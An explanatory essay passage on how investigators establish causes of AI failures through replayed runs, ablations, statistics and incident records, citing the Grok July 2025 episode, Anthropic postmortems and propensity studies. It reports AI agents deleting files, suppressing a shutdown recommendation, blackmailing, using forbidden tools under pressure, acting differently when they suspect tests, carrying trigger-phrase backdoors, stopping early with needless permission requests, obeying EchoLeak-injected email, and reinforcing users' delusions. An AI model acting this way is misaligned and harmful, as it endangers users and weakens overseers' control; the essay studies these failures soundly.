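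Howick and Aronson also mention a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the *extrapolator's circle*. To apply a finding from rats to people, a toxicologist needs to know that the mechanism is the same in both. If she has to study the whole mechanism in people to find that out, she no longer needs the rats. Steel proposes comparing the two species only at the steps where they are likely to differ.

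Large amounts of the sweetener sodium saccharin gave rats bladder tumours, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer once classified saccharin as possibly carcinogenic to humans. Toxicologists then found that the tumours depended on the composition of rat urine, in which crystals form and injure the bladder lining. Human urine has a different composition, and in 1999 the agency withdrew the classification. The toxicologists did not have to work out how bladder cancer develops in people, because the difference in urine was enough to show that the mechanism in rats would not operate in humans.

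## Re-running AI systems with the suspected cause removed and restored

People who investigate an AI failure can often experiment on the system that failed, whereas toxicologists who tested saccharin on rats had to find out whether rats were a fair substitute for humans. If somebody saved the AI system's state, investigators can restart it from the same point hundreds of times, with the suspected cause present in some runs and absent in others.

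Investigators can restart an AI system from a saved state, and nothing carries over from the last run as long as they also reset its files and memory. A clinic cannot do this with a patient, who is older when she takes a drug again, remembers the first reaction and may still have some of the drug in her body. Investigators can also give the AI system copies of its tools, so that a repeated failure harms nobody.

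### From one saved state

The company whose agent deletes customers' files could test its new instructions this way. Suppose it suspects a sentence that tells the agent to keep storage tidy. A careful test would go as follows:

1. Save the state: the conversation so far, the instructions, the files, the settings of the tools and the exact version of the model.
2. Define the failure before looking at any new runs. "Deletes a file that the customer did not ask it to delete" is usable, while "acts recklessly" is not.
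3. Run the unchanged state many times to estimate how often it fails.
4. Remove the suspected sentence and run it again as many times.
5. Restore the sentence and see whether the failures come back. If they do, a change in the model or its tools between batches is a less likely explanation. Mixing the versions in random order is safer still.
6. Replace the sentence with neutral text of equal length. This sham change has the same purpose as the placebo months in SAMSON.
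7. Have someone judge the outputs without knowing which version produced them.

The restart point affects what investigators find. If the agent had already written "I will clear out the old files" by then, removing the sentence about tidiness may change little, because the agent's plan is still in the transcript. Restarting from several points can show where the run went wrong. For example, if the agent deletes files in 3% of runs restarted from the beginning, 4% of those restarted after it listed the folder and 60% of those restarted after it wrote its plan, the run went wrong mostly during planning.

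Neutral text can also change how often a model misbehaves. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, varied how much irrelevant material 23 models had to read in scenarios that gave them a chance to misbehave. With more irrelevant material, Anthropic's models misbehaved more, Meta's misbehaved less, Google's hardly changed, and OpenAI's gave mixed results. A single sham sentence could therefore raise or lower the failure rate, so it would be wise to try several.

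The same study shows why failure needs to be defined carefully. In one scenario, a model had to review records of other AI runs for cheating and recommend whether to halt a release. Recommending release despite the cheating counted as misbehaviour. But many models had not read all the records, so some of the apparent concealment may have been carelessness.

Judging errors distort the results most when failures are rare. Suppose the suspected sentence raises the rate of deletions from 0.5% to 3%, a factor of six, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of the harmless runs. The measured rates will be about 2.5% and 4.9%, so the sentence will seem only to double the risk.

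### How many runs it takes

If the agent deletes files in 3% of runs, there is a 54% chance that twenty runs will include no deletions (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). A developer who removes the sentence, tries the task twenty times and sees no deletions therefore has very little evidence that the sentence was the cause. If the rate were still 3%, it would take about 100 runs for the chance of seeing no deletions to fall below 5%.

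Comparing two failure rates takes more. Suppose the investigators want an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p* to *q*, with the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. They need roughly this many runs of each version:

7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

To tell 3% from 0.5%, they need 7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0050) ÷ 0.000625, or about 430 runs of each, where 7.85 combines the 5% threshold and the 80% chance. If they also restore the sentence and try one sham, the total is about 1,700 runs.

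Large effects take far fewer runs to detect than small ones. In the blackmail experiment, where removing one sentence cut the rate from 86% to 18%, about ten runs with each prompt would have been enough. Distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% takes about 47,000 runs of each version. A company can probably afford that many runs for a short exchange, but not for an agent that works for hours.

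If the rates are 3% and 0.5%, the excess fraction is 83%, so the chance that the sentence caused any given deletion is at least 83%. This figure applies only to runs from this saved state, because a different customer's folder might give different rates.

Investigators can also mislead themselves by searching for a version that fails. Suppose they try twenty wordings of a task, twenty times each, and the true failure rate is 3% for all of them. There is a 92% chance that at least one wording will fail two or more times, an apparent rate of 10% or higher. If they choose that wording, remove the suspected cause and run it again, the rate will probably fall towards 3% whatever they removed. This is regression to the mean, which also makes patients seem to recover when they stop taking a harmless tablet. Järviniemi and colleagues call the mistake *circular analysis* and think it is a common risk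 in research on misbehaving models, because the behaviour is so rare that researchers have to adjust their scenarios until it appears. To avoid it, investigators can discard the runs that led them to choose a version and estimate its failure rate from new runs.

### Grok in July 2025

The best-known public account of this kind of test came from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Users of the social network X can bring Grok into a thread, and on 8 July 2025 it began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of xAI's explanation, and the web page *groks instructies* reproduces the rest.

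According to xAI, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally added eleven old instructions to the ones Grok normally received. Staff noticed offensive replies the next morning and ran what the company calls "multiple ablations and experiments". (An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes.) They blamed three lines, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In xAI's view, these lines led Grok to match whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech. The company switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m., deleted all eleven instructions, and then simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the offensive replies to check that the problem had gone.

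This is good evidence that the instructions raised the rate of offensive replies. The replies followed the update within hours, and the company says no other service using its models had the problem. If the simulated threads produced offensive replies with the instructions and none without them, the instructions made a difference. Switching off the bot adds no evidence about the instructions, since a bot that is off can't post with or without them.

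Outsiders could not check most of this. xAI did not report the number of runs or the failure rates. It also did not say whether anyone restored the lines after removing them, tried neutral text in their place, or judged the replies blind. The numbers matter because the staff suspected eleven lines. If none of the lines had any effect and each had a 5% chance of appearing to have one by luck, the chance that at least one would appear to have an effect is 43% (1 − 0.95^11).

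xAI also didn't say whether it removed the lines one at a time, a method that can mislead in two ways. If either of two lines is enough to cause the replies, removing just one changes nothing, so neither appears to be a cause. If the replies need both lines together, removing either one stops them, so each looks like the whole cause. Investigators can tell these cases apart if they also start from the clean instructions and add the lines singly and in pairs.

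xAI called the update independent of the underlying language model. That is true of the code, but the failure may still have depended on the model. Telling a chatbot to match the tone of a post is an ordinary instruction, and another model might have followed it without praising Hitler. Removing any one of the model, the instructions or the extremist posts might have prevented the failure. Nothing in xAI's account suggests that it tried the same instructions on a different model.

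Some people disputed the explanation. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had said that Grok was too compliant with users' prompts, but Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. The historian Angus Johnston called the company's explanations "easily falsified", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. Unprompted posts count against the idea that users simply manipulated the bot, but they count less against the instructions as the cause, because those could have made Grok more provocative in any thread. Since xAI published the eleven lines, anyone could test them on a Grok model, but nobody outside the company could be sure of using the same model and surrounding code.

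### Finding suspects and testing them together

xAI's staff knew what had changed the night before. Investigators often don't, and then they need a list of suspects. Ezell and colleagues adapted one from human-factors methods such as the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which aviation investigators use. Their framework has three groups:

| Group | What it covers |
|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the software around the model |
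| Contextual factors | How someone has defined the task, the tools, and the information the agent receives |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice |

In 2025, researchers found EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. One analysis divides the causes into three kinds. The system factor was software that failed to filter the malicious text, and the contextual factor was the email. The possible cognitive error was that the model could not distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or could but obeyed them anyway.

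An investigator can use a replay to test contextual factors directly, by removing an email or withholding a tool. Among system factors, she can test the instructions and the surrounding software, for example by adding a filter, but not the model's training. She can't remove a misunderstanding either. Ezell and colleagues treat cognitive errors as categories for describing behaviour and do not assume that an agent thinks as people do. A suspected misunderstanding can still suggest a change to test. If the hidden commands succeed because they resemble the user's requests, clearly marking all incoming email as untrusted should make them succeed less often.

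With many suspects, testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Eleven instructions that can each be present or absent have 2,048 combinations. An investigator can use fewer runs by including or omitting each suspect at random in every run, then estimating all the effects from the whole set of runs.

In a British study, Järviniemi and colleagues did this with twelve conditions in eleven scenarios, collecting 628,653 runs. They built partly on experiments by Anthropic in 2025, in which models acting as company agents sometimes resorted to blackmail. Two of the twelve conditions had made harmful behaviour more common in those experiments: the model's goal conflicted with the company's, or the company was about to replace the model. In one of the eleven scenarios, an assistant picks out important messages for a chief executive, and one message recommends shutting the assistant down.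 The model misbehaves if it suppresses that message.

The study measures effects as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 raises a rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, putting its goal in conflict with people's, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult someone. Whether misbehaving would achieve anything made little difference. This is some evidence that the models were not calculating consequences very closely, although the researchers admit that their scenarios often conveyed whether misbehaving would work more subtly than they conveyed the threats and conflicts.

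Much of the apparent effect of conflicting goals in recent Claude models, where it looked strongest, came from a single scenario. In it, a user asks the assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and not sending it counts as misbehavior. The Claude models often asked the user to confirm first, which a cautious human assistant might also do. When the researchers left out this scenario and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of goals and conflicts shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models.

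### Pressure and long runs

Deadlines and threats resemble the conditions that SPAR-H lists for nuclear operators. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) applied six types of pressure to AI agents, including lack of time, lack of money and threats to the agent itself. Each agent had a task, a safe tool that always returned an error, and a harmful tool that its instructions explicitly forbade. The agent then received up to twelve messages, with increasing pressure and from senders of increasing authority, and could take up to twelve turns after each message.

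By the end of the escalation, agents had used the forbidden tool in an average of 46.9% of scenarios across the models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used it in 79.0%. Without pressure messages, OpenAI's o3 used it in about 2% of scenarios, but Qwen 3 8B, a small model, used it in about 58%.

The agents under pressure also had far more opportunities to misbehave, so pressure may not explain the whole increase. Suppose an agent has a constant 1% chance of using the forbidden tool on every turn, regardless of the messages it receives. It will have used the tool in 11% of scenarios after 12 turns and in 79% after 156, the most that the experiment allowed. A fair comparison would send another group of agents the same number of neutral messages. Sehwag and colleagues report that misuse often began immediately after the first pressure message, which a constant chance per turn would not explain. So pressure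 probably matters, but the totals don't show how much. The safe tool's constant failure matters too, because an agent whose safe tool worked would have had little reason to try the forbidden one.

Another part of the same study isolates a cause better. The researchers gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name but didn't change its function or the warnings about it. OpenAI's o4-mini then used it in 59.3% of scenarios, up from 15.8%. Only the name differed, so length and repeated errors can't explain the increase.

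*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes pressure written into a prompt from pressure that builds up during the work, as the permitted actions become slower, more expensive or impossible. Two agents running on the same model can therefore be under very different pressure because of what has happened earlier in their runs. Restarting a failed agent from its first prompt may never reproduce the conditions in which it failed, so an investigator would need saved states from later in the run.

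### Whether effects multiply or carry over

In Järviniemi and colleagues' statistical model, each factor multiplies the odds of misbehaviour, as in SPAR-H with its correction applied. If a conflict of goals doubles the odds and a threat multiplies them by 1.5, the two together raise a 2% rate of misbehaviour to about 5.8%.

AI researchers could easily test whether effects multiply, but they have done little of this so far. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether one condition had a larger effect when combined with a few of the others, found nothing significant and did not test further. They also re-ran some configurations until they had 30 runs of each, to check how well their statistical model predicted the differences between configurations. Even with details specific to each scenario included, it accounted for only about half of the explainable variation, and this share varied widely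 between AI models and scenarios. The rest may come from conditions that act in combination, or from details that nobody had listed. In one case, the main influence seems to have been which records were randomly selected for the AI model to review.

*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) gives a more direct reason for doubt. It reports two experiments that varied a Qwen model's conditions from different baselines. In one baseline, the environment blocked misaligned actions immediately, and the model misbehaved in 79.7% of cases. Making the model liable for the outcome reduced that to 62.8%, and lowering the stakes reduced it to 68.4%. The other baseline used weaker feedback. Several changes, including making the model liable, had effects in the same direction in both experiments. But the researchers conclude that feedback may change how much the other conditions matter, in which case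 no condition changes the misbehavior rate by a fixed factor.

The direction of an effect carries over from one model to another better than its size does. Järviniemi and colleagues found that giving a model a goal or a conflict of goals increased misbehaviour in 92% of the model-scenario pairs where it had a clear effect. Threats had less consistent effects, and the effect of irrelevant text differed between companies' models. An investigator can therefore draw suspected causes from research on other models, but she has to measure their effects again on the system that failed.

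AI researchers are still better placed than an analyst at a nuclear plant. They can estimate a factor's effect from thousands of randomised runs, while some of SPAR-H's multipliers rest on expert judgement. But the experiments measure behaviour in scenarios that researchers adjusted until models misbehaved, whereas a nuclear plant simulator at least resembles the control room where its crews normally work.

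### Emergent misalignment

Replaying a conversation can't remove a suspected cause that acted during training, so researchers have to train the model again without it. The best-known example is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training on about 6,000 coding tasks whose answers each contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised dictators, gave dangerous advice and wrote that AI should rule over people. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did.

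Further training of any sort might have damaged the model, so the researchers trained others for comparison. Models trained on secure code stayed well behaved. The most informative comparison used the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer-security class. Those models did not become broadly misaligned either. Like the placebo in SAMSON, this comparison separates two exposures that normally come together. The broad misbehaviour came from learning to give flawed code to people who hadn't asked for it, not just from learning to write it.

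In another version, the training answers were insecure only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The trained model misbehaved when the phrase was present and rarely otherwise. Researchers could therefore stop and restart the misbehaviour in a single model by removing and restoring the phrase, but this tests the effect of the phrase, not of the training.

All of this established a cause before anyone had found a mechanism. Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI compared the model's internal activity before and after such training and found a feature that is also active when a model reads the words of morally dubious characters. They then applied the same remove-and-restore test inside the model, with this feature as the suspected cause. Strengthening it in a normal model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them.

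The comparison models had already shown that the insecure code was the cause, so the discovery added little certainty about that, but it helped explain why such narrow training had such broad effects. The model seems to have learned to answer as a certain kind of character would, not just to write a certain kind of code. The discovery also gave developers something to look for in models trained on quite different data, as the discovery of benzo[a]pyrene in soot had done for doctors.

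### When the re-run is a different system

A replay can reproduce only the conditions that were recorded. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record the exact version of the model, its random seeds and settings, and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. They report that in 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default. If a customer takes two months to notice that her files are missing, the transcript may already have been deleted.

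Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. Activity inside the processors disappears first, often before the next request, followed by the full text the model received, unless somebody logged it. An agent's searchable document collections last longer but keep changing. The model's weights and training data last longest. They advise investigators to collect the most short-lived evidence first, even if longer-lasting evidence would prove more.

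A provider can update or retire a model without telling the companies that use it, so a re-run may not test the model that failed. If the failure doesn't recur, investigators can't tell whether removing the suspected cause or updating the model was responsible. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for *model version attestation*, a record that outsiders can verify and that ties an output to the model version, settings and documents behind it. No such system exists yet. Investigators can still run the system with and without the suspected cause on the same day. This won't recover the model that failed, but it keeps updates from confounding the comparison.

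The information a model can look up also changes after an incident, sometimes because of it. During its offensive spell in July, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and the name became a joke across the internet. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the newer Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and sometimes found the joke. Re-running the July failure with live web search would have exposed the model to reports of that failure.

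Investigators can avoid this by giving the agent recordings of the original websites. But the recordings only cover what the agent did the first time, and without the suspected instruction it will probably do something new. Investigators then have to invent the websites' responses, and if those look artificial, the model may treat the whole run as a test.

Models can notice that they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues had a classifier scan 54,398 transcripts for signs that the model suspected or considered that its situation was artificial. It flagged about 35% of them, and the reliable cases all came from Claude models, with the highest rates in the Claude 4.5 family. Such suspicion can distort a replay in either direction. The model may behave better than it did in the original incident, so that a real cause appears harmless. Or it may treat its actions as having no real consequences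 and behave worse, as Claude Mythos 5 may have done when its reasoning described the real internet as a simulation.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also confound the comparison. In the Claude 4.5 models, a conflict of goals or a threat of replacement raised the odds that the model mentioned a test by a factor of up to about two. If an investigator removes a threat and failures become rarer, the threat may have provoked the failures, or it may have made the scenario look so contrived that the model no longer treated it as real. Järviniemi and colleagues considered estimating how much suspicion changed the models' behavior, but their data were too weak to do so.

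A replay that starts from a real transcript is less likely to make the model suspect a test, because everything before the replay begins came from ordinary use. Investigators can also count how often the model mentions a test in each version of the run. If the counts are similar, suspicion is a less likely explanation for the difference in failures, but still a possible one, because models often leave real influences out of their written reasoning.

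### What different investigators can conclude

How much of this an investigator can do depends on their access to the system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product for several weeks and finally makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider, the firm and an outside regulator all investigate.

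| Investigator | Has | Can re-run | Conclusion in the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider (full, or "white-box", access) | Weights, training data and internal activity | The model with altered prompts, training or internal features | High confidence that corrupted training examples caused the steering |
| Firm (partial, or "grey-box", access) | Instructions, logs, documents and tool records | The parts of the system it controls | Medium confidence: a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself |
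| Regulator (no inside access, or "black-box") | Inputs, outputs and reported version numbers | Questions to the current model, or to a substitute | Low confidence: the behaviour is systematic, but its source is unclear |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun made up the case, so its confidence levels illustrate their argument but don't test it. They also describe their method as a first scaffold that nobody has yet tried on a large set of real investigations.

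Their ranking is most convincing for claims about what happened inside the model. An investigator can show that an instruction raises the failure rate without access to the weights, as long as she has the instruction, the saved state, the same version of the model and enough runs. A firm with partial access may have all four. In the invented case, the firm could remove the suspicious document and restore it hundreds of times. If the steering continued unchanged without the document, the firm could largely rule it out as the cause without knowing anything about the training data.

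An outsider with no access is much worse off, because she can't remove an instruction she can't see. People who used Grok on 8 July could have sent it the same post a hundred times and measured how often it replied offensively. That would have shown the failure was real and common, but only xAI could remove the eleven lines to test whether they caused it.

The evidence that disappears fastest is available only to whoever was recording at the time, and the provider usually keeps the evidence that lasts longest. The people harmed by a failure have the most reason to want an explanation but may have neither kind. The provider can run the best experiments but may also have the most to lose from the results. It therefore matters whether the provider publishes its prompts, run counts and failure rates so that others can repeat the experiments.

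## Incident reports and usage records of deployed AI systems

If nobody saved the state of a failed AI system, or its provider does not share its records, investigators have much the same material as a drug-safety centre. They have reports from the people affected, and perhaps records of who used which version and when.

### Grading one agent's failure

Suppose the company whose agent deletes customers' files introduced new instructions on a Monday night, and its provider switched the agent to a newer model the same night. On Wednesday the agent deleted a customer's folder. On Thursday the company went back to the old instructions and the old model, and the agent completed the customer's next 40 tasks without deleting anything. An assessor could grade this incident by the WHO-UMC criteria for drug reactions, but most of them mean less here than they do for a patient:

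| Criterion | This incident | If failures are random | If several components changed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The deletion came two days after the changes | No delay is more typical than another | The timing fits every change equally well |
| Other explanations | The new model, or an unclear request | The old version may sometimes have failed too | Each change is an alternative explanation for the others |
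| Response to removal | No deletions in 40 tasks | A run of luck looks the same | Only the changes as a group come under suspicion |
| Specificity | Many things can lead to a deletion | Keeps its meaning | Keeps its meaning if only one component could leave the trace |

A nine-day delay between taking a drug and developing a rash can suggest that the drug caused it. But if an agent deletes files in 3% of tasks, every task carries the same risk, so the delay between the change and a deletion shows only that the change came first. The 40 tasks without a deletion are also weak evidence, because this would happen about 30% of the time even if the rate were still 3% (0.97^40 ≈ 0.30).

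The new instructions are therefore only a Possible cause of the incident, since the new model could explain it equally well. If the agent had moved the files to a folder whose odd name appeared only in the new instructions, those instructions would almost certainly have played a part, however random the failure and whatever else changed on Monday.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

In early August 2025 some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company could not at first distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent, and found three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models:

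| Fault | Began | Models | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers configured for very long texts | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed from 4 September |
| A wrong setting occasionally made very unsuitable words likely | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Rolled back 2 September |
| New code triggered a compiler fault that could discard the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Rolled back from 4 September |

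The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests sent many more to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Routing was also "sticky", so a server that had handled one request would probably receive the follow-up requests too. Some users therefore got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

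Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because they were noisy and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

The fault would have been hard to detect even with a good evaluation, because it affected only a small share of requests. Suppose a task fails 5% of the time on the right server and 15% of the time on the wrong one. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall failure rate rises to only 5.08%. By the formula for comparing two failure rates, detecting that rise reliably would take about 1.2 million runs before the fault and as many after it. If 16% of requests go to the wrong server, the rate rises to 6.6%, and about 3,300 runs before and 3,300 after would be enough. Anthropic has since decided to run evaluations continuously on the systems that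 serve its customers, because a test that bypasses the faulty routing can't detect the fault, however many times it is run.

Users are an important source of such discoveries. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Different symptoms helped engineers tell the faults apart. The wrong setting could put Thai or Chinese characters into an answer to an English question, and it affected only Anthropic's own service, not the versions of Claude that Amazon and Google host. The compiler fault was harder to diagnose because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on. Engineers eventually wrote a short program that gave the wrong result on the specialised chips and the right result on ordinary processors.

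Anthropic confirmed that the compiler fault affected Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, it had only user complaints consistent with the fault. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the code as a precaution. Sonnet 4 also had the other two faults, which Anthropic corrected in the same weeks, so its better answers in September do not establish whether the compiler fault had ever affected it.

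A plausible mechanism had misled the engineers earlier. In December 2024 they found that the software sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to calculations at mismatched levels of precision, corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding the compiler fault, which now affected users. Like the doctors who expected encainide to save lives, the engineers had an incomplete explanation.

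### Hill's viewpoints applied to AI records

Providers usually know when they made each change, so investigators can quickly rule out any change that came after the problem began. Identifying the cause among the remaining changes is harder. Anthropic did not immediately connect the surge of complaints on 29 August with that day's change, because the change looked routine.

In 2026, a careful outside investigation inferred the wrong cause from timing. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, found Claude Code less effective from about February. Her analysis covered 6,852 sessions. benvanik posted it as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, which links the decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning. Anthropic's Boris Cherny, posting as bcherny, replied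 that the change affected only the display. Saved transcripts no longer contained the reasoning, so anyone who analysed them could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning.

That objection doesn't dispose of the whole analysis. Laurenzo had also counted how often Claude Code stopped early or asked for unnecessary permission, and this rose from zero in early March to about ten times a day. Hidden text can't account for that. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later confirmed a decline and attributed it to three other changes:

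- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning.
- On 26 March it introduced a fault that kept erasing the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour.
- On 16 April it told the model to write less.

None of these can explain a decline in February, although Cherny mentioned two changes that month that could have reduced the amount of reasoning.

The natural equivalent of Hill's gradient is the share of requests that a fault affects. In 2025, complaints surged on the day the share of misrouted requests began to climb, as they should have if the routing was to blame. There should also have been almost no complaints about it from customers on Google's cloud, where the share stayed below 0.0004%, at least 40,000 times smaller than the peak. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic published no complaint counts by platform. Comparing heavy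 and light users is less informative, because people who send more requests encounter more ordinary errors as well as more faults.

Hill looked for agreement between studies in different places, but a difference between platforms can be more useful for locating a fault. If the same model works well on Amazon's servers and badly on Anthropic's, its weights are unlikely to be the cause. Agreement between models can mislead, because five companies' models may make the same mistake after learning from much of the same text. They should not be counted as five independent confirmations. Hill had the same worry about relying on repeats of one kind of study.

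Analogy with human motives is the least reliable guide to the cause of an AI failure. A colleague who stops early and asks for needless permission may be lazy or tired. Users also found Claude Code forgetful, which was fairly accurate because a fault was erasing its notes. But speculating about motives would not have led anyone to the setting responsible, which took effect after an hour of inactivity.

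As with the nickel refinery, the best evidence came from changing the suspected cause. Weeks of testing had found no harm from the instruction to limit final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Engineers then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop in performance when the word limit was included.

### Comparing one user's good and bad requests

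During the routing fault, many users had some conversations on the right servers and some on the wrong ones. Comparing each user's own conversations, known as a self-controlled comparison, removes differences between users in skill, subject and readiness to complain. Suppose 500 users each had one conversation on the right server and one on the wrong server. If 60 complained only about the conversation on the wrong server and 20 only about the one on the right server, the odds ratio is 60 ÷ 20, or 3. If chance alone decides where a new conversation goes, the comparison is close to an experiment.

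The method fails if the investigator treats each message as a separate observation. A bad answer stays in the conversation, and the model processes it again before writing the next one. Because of this carry-over, a message that reaches the right server may still get a poor reply. The user may also react to a bad answer by rephrasing the question or switching models. The failure then changes the later exposure, as fractures did when doctors prescribed sedatives after them.

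The fault that erased Claude Code's reasoning began when a user returned after an hour's break and lasted for the rest of the session, so in a given session every affected message came later than every unaffected one. Later messages may fail more often even without the fault, because the task has become longer and more complicated. An investigator would have to compare the affected messages with equally late messages in sessions that had no such break.

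Using only the first answer in each new conversation avoids most of these problems, unless the product draws on earlier conversations. But it misses any fault that appears only in long sessions.

### When the harmed person is the user

If a chatbot harms its user, the methods of drug safety apply with little change because the patient is human. Psychiatrists have begun to publish cases of people who developed delusions during heavy chatbot use, often under the name "AI psychosis".

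*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman who came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. A chatbot's replies encouraged this belief. Her delusions resolved after she went into hospital and took antipsychotic medication. Three months later they returned, and she needed another short hospital stay.

This resembles a positive rechallenge, but before the relapse she had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted prescription stimulants, which can cause psychosis. Pierre and colleagues write that she had "continued" her immersive use of chatbots. If she was using them while she was well, the recurrence followed her change in medication more closely than any change in chatbot use. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* adds that her first episode followed several sleepless days, and that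 she had risk factors but no history of psychosis. In Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, a psychiatrist not involved in the case said the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

Other cases have different confounders. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages over three months with a chatbot that suggested she had supernatural powers. She also arrived at hospital with a mild fever, confusion and a week of total insomnia, so doctors had to look for a physical illness. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) attribute the psychosis of a man in his thirties to drugs. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

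In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. His chatbot use increased after doctors diagnosed psychosis and started treatment. The increased use can't have caused his original illness, but it may have slowed his recovery.

Chat logs are better evidence than most drug histories. They record use of the chatbot to the minute and can show whether the user or the chatbot first raised the false idea behind a delusion. If the chatbot did, the log helps establish where the delusion's content came from, much as finding the drug triamterene in a kidney stone shows where that material came from. The log can't show whether the person would otherwise have had a different delusion.

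A few striking cases can't settle whether chatbots cause psychosis, because both chatbot use and psychosis are too common. Suppose 30 in every 100,000 adults develop a first psychosis each year, and 100 million adults use chatbots. Even if chatbots were harmless, 30,000 users would develop a first psychosis every year, and many would have chat logs containing their delusions.

Published cases are also hard to count. The review *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists an expert commentary as "Case 21" and a literature review as "Case 22" in its table of cases, so counting the entries does not give the number of patients. The proposed mechanism is provisional. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) suggest that a vulnerable user's beliefs interact with a chatbot's tendency to flatter and make things up.

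Population studies have only just begun. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched an American medical centre's health records to estimate how common such cases are. They describe the earlier evidence as mainly case reports, opinion pieces and simulations, apart from one analysis from Denmark. Medical records can reveal unpublished cases, but only if the doctor asked about chatbots and recorded the answer.

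Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) outline a stronger design in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, using depression as the example. For a year, researchers would follow 13- to 17-year-olds with no earlier diagnosis, measure their chatbot use from surveys and phone logs, and record who became depressed. Depression could still be driving the chatbot use, because teenagers prone to it may turn to chatbots for support. The chatbot may also change between measurements, as if a manufacturer altered a pill's ingredients without changing its name. But Parikh and colleagues note that a change of safety filters can serve as a natural experiment, because it alters many people's exposure on a known date.

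### What incident counts leave out

Public databases of AI incidents draw mainly on news stories. The number of recorded incidents can rise because journalists report more cases, because more people use AI, or because each use has become more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, try to distinguish these causes by asking a precise question and estimating harm and exposure separately. Their worked example concerns conversations in which Americans seek a chatbot's support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask how many of these conversations each year involve the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them.

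| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 |
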